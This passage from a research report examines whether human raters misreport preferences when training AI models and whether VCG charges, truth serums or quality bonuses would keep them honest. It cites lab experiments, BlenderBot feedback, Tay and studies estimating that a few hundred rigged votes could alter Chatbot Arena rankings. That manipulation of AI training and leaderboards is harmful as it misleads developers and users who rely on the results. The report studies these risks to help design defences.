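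Payments help far more in the example with ten raters and a common second choice. If the raters report honest values in money, VCG selects the second choice and achieves the full 9.9. It charges nobody, because removing any one rater would not change which model is chosen, but the possibility of a charge is enough to deter lying.

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a strategyproof rule as one that in effect gives each rater a menu of possible models, which depends only on what the others report. The developer must deploy each rater's favourite from their menu. Without payments, the developer has to restrict the menus until the favourites coincide, because all the raters share one model. VCG puts a price on each model, so the developer can offer every rater all the models, and the prices lead the raters to choose the same one. Raters can pay to change the model if they care enough about it,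 or keep their money.

If a median or a vote is used instead of prices, raters don't have to value their preferences in dollars, wealthier raters gain no advantage, and people with unusual views don't face high charges. Each person's opinion counts once, or according to a weight fixed in advance. People in a minority pay nothing to state a preference, but they may be outvoted.

Neither the median nor the vote gives a careless rater a reason to read the answers. A developer could pay for effort separately, for example with a bonus for consistent answers to repeated questions, and still combine the ratings with a median. It would then need money only for the raters who don't care about the model.

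## Do raters misreport to steer the model?

Charging raters for influence is worthwhile only if they misreport to steer the model. If they mostly guess to save time, the developer should pay for careful work instead. The theoretical papers rely on modelling assumptions about raters' motives, not findings about raters at work. Liu and colleagues assume that raters mean no harm, while *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* assumes that they want to influence the final model, and calls this closer to "real-world strategic behavior".

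One search of the preprint server arXiv and one of the wider web found no documented case of a hired rater slanting judgements for political, commercial or personal reasons. These were the only two searches, and they did not cover peer review or product ratings, where strategic scoring might also occur. A developer that caught a rater slanting judgements would have little reason to publicise it, so the lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that the behaviour is rare. The nearest measurements come from laboratory games, live chatbots, public voting sites and crowd work.

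### Why disagreement proves neither motive

Raters often disagree. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives agreement rates of 76% among raters whom OpenAI had selected partly for agreeing with each other, and 63% among Anthropic's. It is tempting to blame the remainder on bad raters, but quite different pools can produce the same figure:

- Honest, careful raters who split 75 to 25 on every question agree 62.5% of the time.
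- If all raters have the same preference but half of them flip a coin, they also agree 62.5% of the time.
- If all raters have the same preference but a quarter vote against it to move the model, the figure is again 62.5%.

A slant in one direction is more suggestive of misreporting, but it can be sincere, because a conservative and a liberal may honestly read the same sentence differently. *Whose truth is it anyway* describes a Dutch experiment, closely replicated in the United States, in which raters' ideology and political knowledge could affect how they judged political stances.

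Some reports don't reflect a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two sets of ratings and found that inconsistencies leaned systematically in particular directions. Dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) adapts an older experiment to AI ratings. In the older experiment, researchers asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave confident reasons for choices they had never made. Raters who do this are neither lying nor saving effort, so it is hard to see what either kind of payment would correct.

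Better evidence comes from changing something that should affect only strategic raters or only careless ones. Strategic raters should respond to whether their ratings will train a model and how much weight those ratings carry, while careless raters should respond to pay, deadlines and the chance of a check. A developer could train a model on the ratings of a randomly chosen half of its raters, tell every rater beforehand whether their ratings will be used, and compare the two groups' answers to the same questions. If the answers used for training leaned further toward the raters' known views, that would suggest steering. But raters who know they are training a public model might instead think they are being asked what it should tell everyone, and answer that question honestly.

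### People who know they are training an AI

The closest experiments to this design use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) recruited 217 people to each respond to 24 offers for splitting $10. They told about half the participants that their responses would train an AI that they would meet in a later session. This group rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the control group, but the two groups treated offers of $4 to $6 alike.

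A second experiment, with 339 recruits, added a group who learned that only other people would face the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as those who were training it for themselves. This suggests that people are willing to shape an AI for strangers, which is relevant to contract workers.

Participants paid little to do so. The bonus was 5% of a participant's earnings from one randomly drawn round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was drawn, or about 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently if more money were at stake.

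It is also unclear whether participants were trying to steer the model. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), some participants returned for another session and learned that their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept up their changed behaviour, although someone calculating their influence would have stopped. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants could have earned the most, both immediately and later, by accepting unfair offers, yet they still tended to reject them. The researchers attributed this more to intuition than to deliberation. Wouter Kool, one of the three, said in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". In the 2023 experiments, the training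 groups also saw a picture of a webcam on every round, so feeling watched could explain part of the difference.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites earlier work as showing that annotators sometimes override their own judgement to instil norms in a model. The ultimatum-game experiments show that telling people about the training can change what they do, which the Battling Influencers simulation could not show. They don't show annotators overriding their judgement, though, because no participant compared two answers. The participants also may not have been calculating how to act, and a charge works by changing a rater's calculations.

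### Users who rate a live system

Strategic behavior is easier to see where people expect a personal benefit. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 750 people used a custom-built music player. Participants who were told that the algorithm learned mainly from "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who were told it learned from listening time. Participants who expected personal recommendations also pressed the buttons 3.6 more times than those who didn't. The increase was 4.7 among frequent Spotify users and 1.5 among the rest, which fits the idea that people with more at stake try harder to steer the algorithm.

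However, most of these participants may have pressed "like" more often to give the algorithm more true information through the signal they thought it used, which isn't misreporting. A survey taken after the experiment is better evidence of misreporting. Nearly half said that they adapt their behaviour on real platforms, and some said that they ignore things they like to avoid getting too much of the same. But chatbot users gain far less than music listeners from the same effort, because their ratings are pooled with everyone else's to train one shared model, while a listener's behaviour shapes their own recommendations.

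BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the American public in August 2022, comes closer. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 of its conversations and classed about 60,000 as adversarial because a safety program had flagged more than 5% of the messages in each. They then asked crowd workers to judge a sample of the chatbot's messages, including many that users had rated.

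| User's rating of the message | Crowd workers called it good (standard conversations) | Crowd workers called it good (adversarial conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| None | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs down: nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Thumbs down: inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Thumbs down: off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |

The messages that hostile users liked looked slightly better than the ones they left alone. If these users had systematically reversed their ratings, the liked messages would have looked worse. Xu and colleagues infer that much of the feedback in conversations with hostile users may be genuine, although it was somewhat less reliable for likes and for messages marked inappropriate.

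Xu and colleagues also tried a filter from *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), which is about separating helpful users from unengaged and malicious ones. The filter drops users whose ratings too often contradict a model's predictions. It raised the reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. The gain was small, so either bad-faith ratings did limited damage or the filter missed many of them. The filter could also have removed honest people with unusual tastes.

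Users have deliberately steered a live system at least once. As Treiman and colleagues recount, Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations, and shut it down within 16 hours because users were teaching it to be racist, sexist and antisemitic. They did this by talking to it rather than by rating its answers. Their motive looks more like malice or mischief than a wish for a better chatbot, and a charge is least effective at deterring malice and mischief.

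### Votes on model-comparison sites

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers, as raters do in RLHF. Some people have an obvious reason to cheat, because companies use the rankings in their marketing and there is a betting market on them. Struct's *Will Mistral AI have the top AI model on December 31* lists a trading volume of $447,000 for a single question that the leaderboard would settle.

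*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that an attacker could alter the rankings with roughly a thousand votes if the site lacked bot protection and other defences. The attack was tested on an offline copy, and the site's developers collaborated on countermeasures. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) lowers the estimate to hundreds of votes, using a record of about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. Its more efficient strategies also use votes in contests without the favoured model. This works because the ranking formula links all the models' scores, so a vote that lowers a rival's score can help the favourite.

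A few votes can change the rankings even without an attack. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes a study by MIT and IBM Research in which removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. Those two votes were unusual, but nothing suggests they were dishonest.

These results show how easily someone could rig the votes, but not how often people do. The small number of votes needed also applies poorly to training. On a leaderboard, a few votes can change which of two nearly tied models ranks first. A reward model doesn't turn small score differences into ranks, so two false ratings among 57,477 would normally leave the trained model's behaviour almost unchanged. The finding about linked scores applies better to training, because reward models are fitted with a similar formula. Contract raters have less freedom than the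 attackers in these studies, because the developer usually decides which questions they see.

### Crowd workers who use language models

Evidence that workers save effort is much easier to find. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) used keystroke records and a detector for machine-written text to estimate that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had used language models for 33–46% of their summaries of medical abstracts. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the share at about 30% for a similar task. Asking workers not to use the models and making the models harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half.

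*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms. Its tests flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk as using language models. The samples are small, but the gap is large. Both groups had approval ratings above 98% from earlier jobs, so requiring a high rating did little to screen out language model use on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, a sign that some of them may have been working together.

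These figures come from writing tasks and surveys, so a developer can't use them to estimate what share of its ratings come from machines. Choosing between two answers takes one click, and a rater who doesn't want to read them can guess faster than they can consult a chatbot. The figures still show that many crowd workers will skip the work if they can, and the case for quality pay depends on that assumption.

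In the 2023 prevention study, summaries written with a language model were good but similar to one another, and workers who were asked not to use one included fewer of the essential keywords. For preference ratings, the similarity is the problem. If many raters consult the same chatbot, their answers will lean the same way as the chatbot's, and the developer will see a consistent slant that resembles a campaign even though no rater wanted to steer the model.

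Contractors may also have little choice but to work fast. *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*, a SlashGear article by a former rater, describes time limits too short for careful work, as did many of the raters the Guardian interviewed. A bonus for careful reading would do little if raters don't have time for it.

### Which groups have something to gain

A rater needs both a stake in the model and enough influence to make lying worthwhile. The table isolates influence. It assumes that the model sits at the average of all reports on a scale from 0 to 1, that everyone else's reports average 0.5, and that each rater's true position is 0.7. The gain is the fall in the rater's squared distance from the model when they report 1 instead of the truth. (The shares are invented for illustration.)

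| Rater | Share of the ratings | How far the lie moves the model | Gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, one of a million | 0.0001% | 0.0000003 | 0.0000001 |
| Contractor, one of 5,000 | 0.02% | 0.00006 | 0.00002 |
| Volunteer, one of 200 | 0.5% | 0.0015 | 0.0006 |
| Organisation supplying a large dataset | 30% | 0.09 | 0.017 |

The organisation would gain about 700 times as much from misreporting as the contractor, even if it cares no more about the result. It may well care more, since a company could want the model to favour its products, and a campaign group could want it to favour a cause. It can also instruct all its raters to misreport in the same direction, and has the resources to work out by how much. The searches found no case of an organisation doing this, so the argument is based on what it stands to gain, not on observed misconduct.

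An hourly contractor is at the other extreme. The SlashGear writer never knew which company's AI the work was shaping, which would make it hard to slant ratings for commercial reasons, though not for political ones. In a statement to the Guardian, reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), Google described its contractors' ratings as "one of many aggregated data points". Google has an interest in playing down their role, but each rater in a large pool does have very little influence. A contractor on a small specialist panel is an exception, because their share of the ratings could be closer to the organisation's than to that of a rater in a large pool. Among hourly contractors, careless work is a better-documented risk than deliberate misreporting.

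Volunteers in a public consultation on a model's values probably care the most, and the ultimatum-game experiments suggest that some would act on behalf of people they will never meet. One volunteer among 200 still has little effect, but 60 who coordinate have a 30% share, the same as the organisation in the table. However, a VCG charge does not reliably deter a group that acts together.

Ordinary users have a stake in how the model behaves, but each has almost no influence over it. A developer that charged them for a thumbs-up would probably get very few. Only 31% of BlenderBot 3's users gave any ratings, even though rating was free. A charge on influence could therefore plausibly target large data suppliers and members of small panels, but hardly any of the contractors and users who make up most raters.

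## Do people tell the truth when payment makes it their best choice?

A VCG charge or a quality bonus changes what raters report only if they notice that the truth pays best. To test this, economists usually assign participants their opinions. They tell a participant that a project is worth 70 to her, pay her as though it were, and count how often she reports 70. They can then compare her reports with a known truth, which a developer asking for real opinions doesn't have.

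### Laboratory tests of a VCG charge

Most of these tests use the pivotal mechanism, the form of VCG for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to build a park. Each person reports what the park is worth to them after paying their share of the cost, and the group builds it if the reports add up to zero or more. Anyone whose report changes the decision pays the amount that the others lose from the change. Suppose the park is worth −6 to one person and 8 to another. If both report truthfully, the total is 2 and the group builds it. The second person then pays 6, because her report changed the decision and the first person loses 6 as a result.

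In early experiments, few reports were truthful. In *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000) found that people failed to reveal their values far more than earlier research had suggested. They blamed a "fundamental failure of the mechanism" and advised against considering it further for practical use. In a Japanese paper on learning under the pivotal mechanism, Soyama and Mori (2009) put the share of truthful reports at about 10% in that experiment and about 17% in a later one by Mori and Kawagoe (2001).

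Mori and Kawagoe attribute the failure to the many ties in the payoffs. A truthful report never does worse than another, but in any given situation some other report does just as well. Suppose the park is worth 8 to the second person. If the first person reports −6, she gets the park and pays 6 whether she reports 8, 10 or 20. Reporting 10 hurts her only if the first person reports something like −9, because she would then pay 9 for a park worth 8. To see that 8 is her best report, she has to compare her choices across every report the other person might make.

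*Secure Implementation*, a Japanese article by Saijo and Yamato (2007), reports that the share of truthful reports rose from just under 20% to nearly half when Mori and Kawagoe gave participants detailed payoff tables as well as the rule. Practicing payoff calculations beforehand seems to have almost no effect. Masuda and colleagues (2022) also raised truthful bidding from 20% to 47% in an auction of several identical items by advising participants to bid their true values, though some may have followed the advice without understanding it.

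In *Secure Implementation Experiments*, Saijo, Cason and Sjostrom (2003) tested whether the ties were the problem by comparing the pivotal mechanism with a version of VCG in which telling the truth is the only equilibrium. They ran four sessions of 20 people each at universities in Tokyo and Indiana. Participants saw a table of payoffs but no explanation of the rule behind it, and faced a different partner in each of eight or ten rounds.

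Half of the participants played the park game above, with values of −6 and 8. The others each had an ideal amount of a public good, 12 for one partner and 17 for the other. Each pair got the average of its two reports, and each person lost the squared distance between that average and their own ideal. Each person also paid the squared distance between the average and their partner's report, the same charge as in the earlier example with three raters.

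Both partners were truthful in 90 of 180 pairs (50%) in the park game and in 146 of 180 (81%) in the averaging game. If partners chose independently, about 71% and 90% of individual reports were truthful. Untruthful reports harmed the decision less than they harmed the record of people's values. In the park game, 60 of the 90 pairs that were not fully truthful still correctly built the park.

The averaging game is probably the best laboratory evidence for charging raters, because it is so close to the charge that Park and colleagues propose. But its participants could look up their payoff for every combination of reports, and a rater judging chatbot answers would have no such table. Saijo (2004), in *Design Science*, also doubts that a scheme with a single equilibrium could work in practice if people must report their full preferences. A rater comparing two answers reports much less, although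 the developer then has to infer the rest.

### Learning from the charge

Soyama and Mori tested whether people could learn to be truthful without a table. An experimenter read the rules aloud, and each participant played 18 rounds against a computer that picked its reports at random. Participants could report 50, 70 or 90, and their true value was always 70, so a person choosing at random would tell the truth a third of the time. Twenty students each played two sessions of a game with a yes-or-no project. Another 33 played a game in which the size of the project depended on the reports, much as in the averaging game.

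| | Truthful in rounds 1–9 | Truthful in rounds 10–18 | Participants truthful from round 16 or earlier to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no project | 49.2% | 57.8% | 25.0% |
| Project of variable size | 45.5% | 85.9% | 81.8% |

Explaining the rules did little to get people to tell the truth in either game. In the second game, they learned from their earnings, because every false report earned them 100 or 160 yen less than the truth. In the yes-or-no game with a cheaper project, reporting 90 cost them nothing in 12 of the 18 rounds, so they could learn much less from their earnings.

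Raters would have even less chance to learn. In a pool of a thousand, the cost of a lie would be too small for anyone to notice on a bill. A developer is also unlikely to train a new model and send out new charges 18 times while the same raters try different reports. Raters would have a better chance of learning in a small panel with large charges and frequent rounds.

In an earlier experiment that Soyama and Mori describe, the participant's true value changed from round to round, and 64.1% of reports were truthful. Many of the people who misreported seemed to ignore the charge and choose the report that would have been best without it. A rater who made this mistake would exaggerate as much as they would without the charge, and would then have to pay it.

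Ties can't explain every failure. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* (Murphy, 2012) describes experiments in which a buyer and a seller submit offers simultaneously and receive a bonus if they reach a deal. A large enough bonus makes the truthful offer strictly better than any other, but people kept shading their offers. They may have brought the habit from ordinary haggling, where naming your true price is usually a mistake. Raters who are used to exaggerating in reviews and surveys could bring a similar habit to a VCG scheme.

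People may also reach good decisions without a scheme that makes truth-telling their best choice. *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* reports an experiment in which participants knew each other's payoffs. Asking for voluntary contributions did better than the pivotal mechanism at producing efficient results, leaving nobody worse off, and maximizing the total surplus. Thousands of raters wouldn't know each other's preferences, so the result applies better to a few organisations sharing a model.

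Replacing the charge with a median would not remove the ties. Saijo and Yamato include a form of median voting among the truthful schemes that have bad equilibria. For example, if five raters with true positions between 0.2 and 0.9 all report 0, the median is 0 and no single rater can change it, although all five would prefer 0.2. Raters who exaggerate under a median often lose nothing, so it is harder for them to learn from experience that telling the truth is best.

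### Obviously strategy-proof schemes

The economist Shengwu Li proposed a more general account of why people fail to tell the truth even when a scheme makes it their best choice. In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017), he calls a strategy obviously dominant if, at any point where a person might first depart from it, the worst possible outcome of following it is at least as good as the best possible outcome of departing. A scheme is obviously strategy-proof if telling the truth is obviously dominant for everyone. People can then see that truth is best without considering everything others might do.

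The sealed second-price auction fails the test. A bidder who values the item at 6 might win nothing if she bids 6, and might win at a price of 1 and gain 5 if she bids 8. The comparison is unfair because a bid of 6 would also have won at that price, but to see this she has to compare her two bids against the same bids from others.

A rising-price auction sells the item to the same person at essentially the same price as a sealed-bid second-price auction, but bidders can work out their best strategy more easily. The auctioneer raises the price until only one bidder is left. Suppose a bidder values the item at 6 and the price has reached 4. She gets nothing if she leaves, and she can't lose money by staying until 6. Once the price reaches 6, staying can only lose her money. Games with this property are called obviously strategy-proof. In Li's laboratory experiments, participants played their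 best strategy more often in these games than in equivalent games that were only strategy-proof.

The VCG charge on raters also fails the test. In the example with three raters, the rater at 0.9 bears a combined loss and charge of 0.540 if she reports truthfully and the other two report 0. If she reports 1 and the other two report 0.9, the total is only 0.003. For any fixed reports by the other two, telling the truth is better for her, but a rater who only compares good and bad results could easily conclude that exaggerating is worth a try.

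A developer could make the choice easier by showing the rater the charge for each position of the model. She then only has to pick the combination of position and charge she likes best. But her charges depend on the other raters' final reports, so only the last rater to report can see an accurate list.

Obvious strategy-proofness has not always improved behaviour. Arribillaga and colleagues devised an obviously strategy-proof way to divide a fixed supply among people who each want a certain amount, but in a laboratory test it did no better than the direct version. A procedure with many steps can be confusing even if each step passes Li's test.

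### Paying for honest opinions

The Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, has done fairly well with human participants. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognized. A third of the items were invented, so anyone who claimed to recognize them was wrong or lying. Participants whose pay depended on their truth-serum scores claimed to know fewer of the invented items than control groups did, even when they also had an incentive to exaggerate. Paying people by their scores also worked better than asking them to swear an oath.

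Some participants in that study received payments based on their scores without any explanation. They claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, which suggests that they learned from the payments alone, as players did in Soyama and Mori's variable-size game. In *Validating Bayesian Truth Serum in Large-Scale Online Human Experiments*, Frank and colleagues (2017) tested the method on much larger groups. They knew roughly how honest answers to their questions should be distributed, but not which individuals were lying. The truth serum brought the answers closer to that distribution.

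Both studies catch people giving factually false answers, but they don't show that a rater with unpopular tastes would report them honestly. Frank and colleagues also tried payments in a marketing survey. The payments changed people's answers, but the researchers had no distribution of honest answers to compare them with, so they couldn't tell whether the new answers were more honest.

Results are less encouraging for peer prediction, which pays people according to how their reports compare with other people's. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams had online participants play a repeated game in which each saw a private signal and then made a report about it. Players paid through peer prediction learned to coordinate on reports that revealed nothing about their signals. Most players who received flat pay were consistently truthful.

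This experiment shows that the bad equilibria in the theory can occur with real people, and that incentives can reduce honesty that was already there. But seeing the signal took no effort, so players on flat pay saved no effort by guessing. A rater who has to read two long answers would have more reason to guess under flat pay. The players could also adjust to one another over many rounds, which is harder for contract workers who never see each other's answers.

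Explaining how a payment works can reduce honesty. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, studied a scoring rule that economists use to learn how likely people think an event is. The rule gives each participant a chance of winning a fixed prize, and that chance falls as the squared error of their forecast grows. Stating the true probability maximizes the chance of winning, regardless of a person's attitude to risk. The researchers could recognize false reports because they gave participants the information needed to work out the true probability. Participants who received detailed information on the incentives made more false reports than those who didn't, and the errors tended towards the middle of the scale.

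Arithmetic shows why a report near the middle of the scale might look attractive. Suppose the true probability of an event is 20%, and the chance of winning is one minus the squared error.

| Forecast | Chance of winning if the event happens | Chance of winning if it doesn't | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (truth) | 36% | 96% | 84% |
| 30% | 51% | 91% | 83% |

Moving to 30% improves the bad result by 15 percentage points and lowers the overall result by only one point. People might well make that trade if they study the payments closely, but they would have no reason to consider it if they heard only that honesty pays best.

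This seems to conflict with the finding that payoff tables made people more truthful in the pivotal mechanism. The difference may be that Mori and Kawagoe's participants rarely told the truth at first, so better information could correct their mistakes. In the forecasting task, many people would have told the truth by default, and the information led some of them to misreport. If raters are mostly honest already, a developer might do better to tell them truthfully that honesty pays best than to explain the formula. But this relies on raters trusting the developer, and any who study the formula themselves will still find the same trade.

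### Fines as prices and unpaid honesty

Money can change a person's other motives, but the standard utility formula only adds a charge to them. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten day-care centres in Israel where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine for lateness. More parents then came late, and the number stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping the staff waiting, but came to see lateness as a service they could buy.

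A VCG charge is designed to make raters pay for influence. It could backfire if raters stop feeling that they ought to be honest and the charge is too small to make up for it. In a large pool, a slight reluctance to lie probably does more than the charge to keep raters honest, so charging them a tiny amount for influence could make them less honest overall.

Small rewards can reduce effort. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini sent high-school students to collect donations for charity. Students who received 1% of what they raised collected less than students who received nothing. Those who received 10% collected more than the 1% group but no more than the unpaid students. This effect matters most for volunteers, because contract workers already expect pay and a bonus is less likely to change what the job means to them.

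*Can Communication Solve the Holdout Problem* examines how far a designer can rely on people's dislike of lying. A holdout problem arises when a plan needs the agreement of several people, each of whom can demand too much in return. The results suggest that describing a scheme so that people see misreporting as lying can make it more efficient, because they are then less willing to misreport. In some settings, a scheme that works only if people are honest can do better than the best scheme designed for people who lie whenever lying benefits them. A developer could try this cheaply by asking raters in plain words for their honest preference before introducing any charge.

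Raters may also resent paying for being different. Saijo objects to schemes that fine the one participant who names a different number from everybody else, and asks what legal basis there could be for punishing a person for "merely providing information different from others". Raters with unusual tastes could make a similar complaint about output agreement or a VCG charge. A rater who thinks the scheme is unfair might quit or give the popular answer to avoid trouble, and neither would help the developer learn what people want.

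### Weibo's payments for corrections

Weibo, a large Chinese social media platform, lets users write corrections to misleading posts and reviews the corrections before displaying them. Users did this for free until 7 May 2025, when Weibo began paying 5 to 50 yuan (roughly $0.70 to $7) for approved corrections. The amount depends partly on how misleading the post is and how quickly the correction appears. Only the first approved correction to a post earns money, and each account can receive at most three payments a day.

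*When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 90 days of the policy with a projection from the 90 days before it. The table gives daily averages.

| | Projected without payments | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Active contributors | 22.1 | 37.7 |
| Corrections written | 32.0 | 76.6 |
| Corrections displayed | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 3.52 | 3.52 |

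People wrote 139.5% more corrections than projected (90% credible interval 84.5% to 220.4%), and the increase was largest soon after the payments began. Average quality was close to the projection, but the interval ran from about a quarter of a point below it to a quarter of a point above, so a modest change in either direction is possible. The small drop in displayed corrections is also well within the margin of error.

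The rise in contributors suggests that the payments attracted more people than they drove away. Crowding out is still possible, because newcomers may have replaced earlier volunteers who left. Lin and colleagues had no payment records, so they couldn't compare people who earned money with people who didn't. They also had no similar group of users without access to payments, so another change on the platform around the same time could explain part of the increase.

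The study provides little evidence about truth-telling. A language model scored the corrections for relevance, evidence, objectivity, helpfulness and fluency, and a writer could score well on all five while correcting only posts from the political side they dislike. The payment resembles a bonus for passing an expert check, combined with a race to be first, and isn't designed to make honesty each person's best choice.

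A quality bonus encourages care only if people believe that care improves their chance of passing. In the interviews, one contributor compared submitting a correction to "buying a lottery ticket", and others struggled to work out why Weibo had rejected their work. If people underestimate how much care helps, the developer has to offer a larger bonus, however accurate the checks are.

### An experiment with raters

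People did not compare chatbot answers in any of these experiments. Sun et al. and Landolt et al. tested their VCG charges only in simulations, so the evidence that a charge would work on raters comes from experiments with parks, auctions and numbers on a scale.

A direct test could assign raters their preferences, so that the researcher knows what every truthful rating should be. The researcher might tell some raters that they will earn more if the final model gives shorter answers, give others the opposite goal or a milder one, and train a small model on each group's ratings. One set of groups would receive flat pay, and a second would face a VCG charge with the formula explained. A third would face the same charge but hear only that honest ratings pay best, and a fourth would receive flat pay and a request for honesty. The fourth set is needed because the charge is worth collecting only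 if it works better than a request.

An experiment would need about 385 independent raters in each condition to distinguish a 60% rate of truthful reporting from a 50% rate, by the usual statistical standards. Raters who share a model affect each other's choices, so the real number would be higher. The experiment should also vary the size of the groups, because a charge that works among five raters who can see its effects may fail among 500 who can't.

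Raters don't hold assigned preferences with conviction, so a second stage would have to use their real opinions on topics such as politics or religion. The researcher could collect these in an anonymous survey some weeks earlier, before mentioning any model or payment, and then measure how far each rater's paid ratings differed from their survey answers. The researcher would need to report results for raters with minority opinions separately, because a payment that pushed them towards the majority's answers would also raise average agreement among raters.

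## Can misreporting be monitored and the charge collected?

A researcher who assigns people their preferences can immediately see when someone lies, but a developer with real raters can't. This is a problem if the developer wants to fine raters for lying, because it would have to prove what they privately prefer. It doesn't need that proof for a VCG charge, which is calculated from the reports alone and which honest raters pay too.

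The VCG charge therefore avoids the hardest part of enforcement. The developer still has to know that each account belongs to a different person and that these people decide separately. It also has to calculate the charge and get the money. (The worked examples below are this report's own arithmetic unless the text attributes them to a source.)

### Proving that a rater lied

On a question of taste, only the rater knows whether the rating is honest. In the simulation by Wu and colleagues, a rater whose true position was −0.1 labelled answers as though it were −0.536. An honest rater at −0.536 would have given each label with the same probability, so no statistical test of the labels alone could tell the two apart, however many labels the rater supplied.

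Consistency checks can detect when a rater's answers contradict each other, such as when the rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or reverses an earlier choice. But careless, tired or undecided raters also contradict themselves, while a rater who lies according to a plan may rarely do so.

Comparing paid ratings with an earlier survey doesn't establish whether a rater misreported, because people change their minds, and a rater who expects the comparison can give the same false answer twice. Telling only some raters that their ratings will train a model could reveal that raters as a group slant their answers, but it wouldn't identify which of them to charge.

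Removing raters from the pool is a cruder sanction. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists whether to remove raters who give "too many unexpected responses" among the choices developers must make, and finds that technical reports often justify such choices only partly or not at all. Removing raters for unexpected answers penalizes those who truthfully report unusual preferences. It is easier to defend for questions with a trusted answer, because an unexpected response to those is wrong.

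### How small the charge becomes

If the model sits at the mean of the reports and each rater's loss is the squared distance from it, the VCG charge has a simple form. Suppose there are N raters, one reports x, and the others' reports average m. Adding this rater moves the model from m by (x − m)/N. The others' total loss is smallest at m, and it rises by the square of that movement for each of the N − 1 of them, so

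charge = (N − 1)/N² × (x − m)²

In the earlier three-rater example, one rater was at 0.9 and the others averaged 0.3, a gap of 0.6. The table keeps that gap and changes the number of raters. One unit of squared distance is the loss of a rater who gets a model at the opposite end of the scale. The last column shows how many dollars that unit would have to be worth for the charge to cover the cost of sending and collecting each bill, assumed to be 30 cents.

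| Raters | How far the rater moves the model | Charge | Value of one unit at which the charge covers a 30-cent bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.08 | $3.75 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.0036 | $84 |
| 1,000 | 0.0006 | 0.00036 | $834 |
| 10,000 | 0.00006 | 0.000036 | $8,334 |

With 10,000 raters, billing makes sense only if a rater would pay more than $8,000 to move the model from one end of the scale to the other. Few people would pay that much to change the length of a chatbot's answers.

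A developer can avoid separate bills by deducting the charges from a contract worker's pay. If the same gap arose on 1,000 independent questions, the charges would total 0.036 units. A single deduction that cost 30 cents to make would then pay for itself once a unit was worth about $8.33 on each question. This doesn't work for users, who aren't paid.

Even if the charge were cheap to collect, it would be a very weak deterrent. With 10,000 raters, one who exaggerates by 0.1 ends up only 0.000001 units worse off than if they had told the truth. If 1,000 of them exaggerate by 0.1 in the same direction, each for their own reasons, the model moves by 0.01 and the raters' total loss rises by a whole unit. The charge still makes each of them only 0.000001 units worse off for exaggerating, because the formula treats everyone else's report as true.

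### Raters who act together

The VCG guarantee covers raters who decide separately. Suppose there are five raters, three with true positions of 0.2 and two with true positions of 0.8. If everyone reports honestly, the model ends up at 0.44, and each rater at 0.8 bears a loss of 0.130 and a charge of 0.032, or 0.162 in total. The table shows this total for one of those two raters, depending on what both report.

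| | The other reports 0.8 (truth) | The other reports 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports 0.8 (truth) | 0.162 | 0.128 |
| Reports 1 | 0.170 | 0.136 |

If both report 1, each bears 0.136 instead of 0.162. Their lies move the model to 0.52, and each lie makes the other's report look less unusual, which keeps their charges down. What each of the three raters at 0.2 bears rises from 0.072 to 0.128, partly because their reports are now further from everyone else's, so they owe more.

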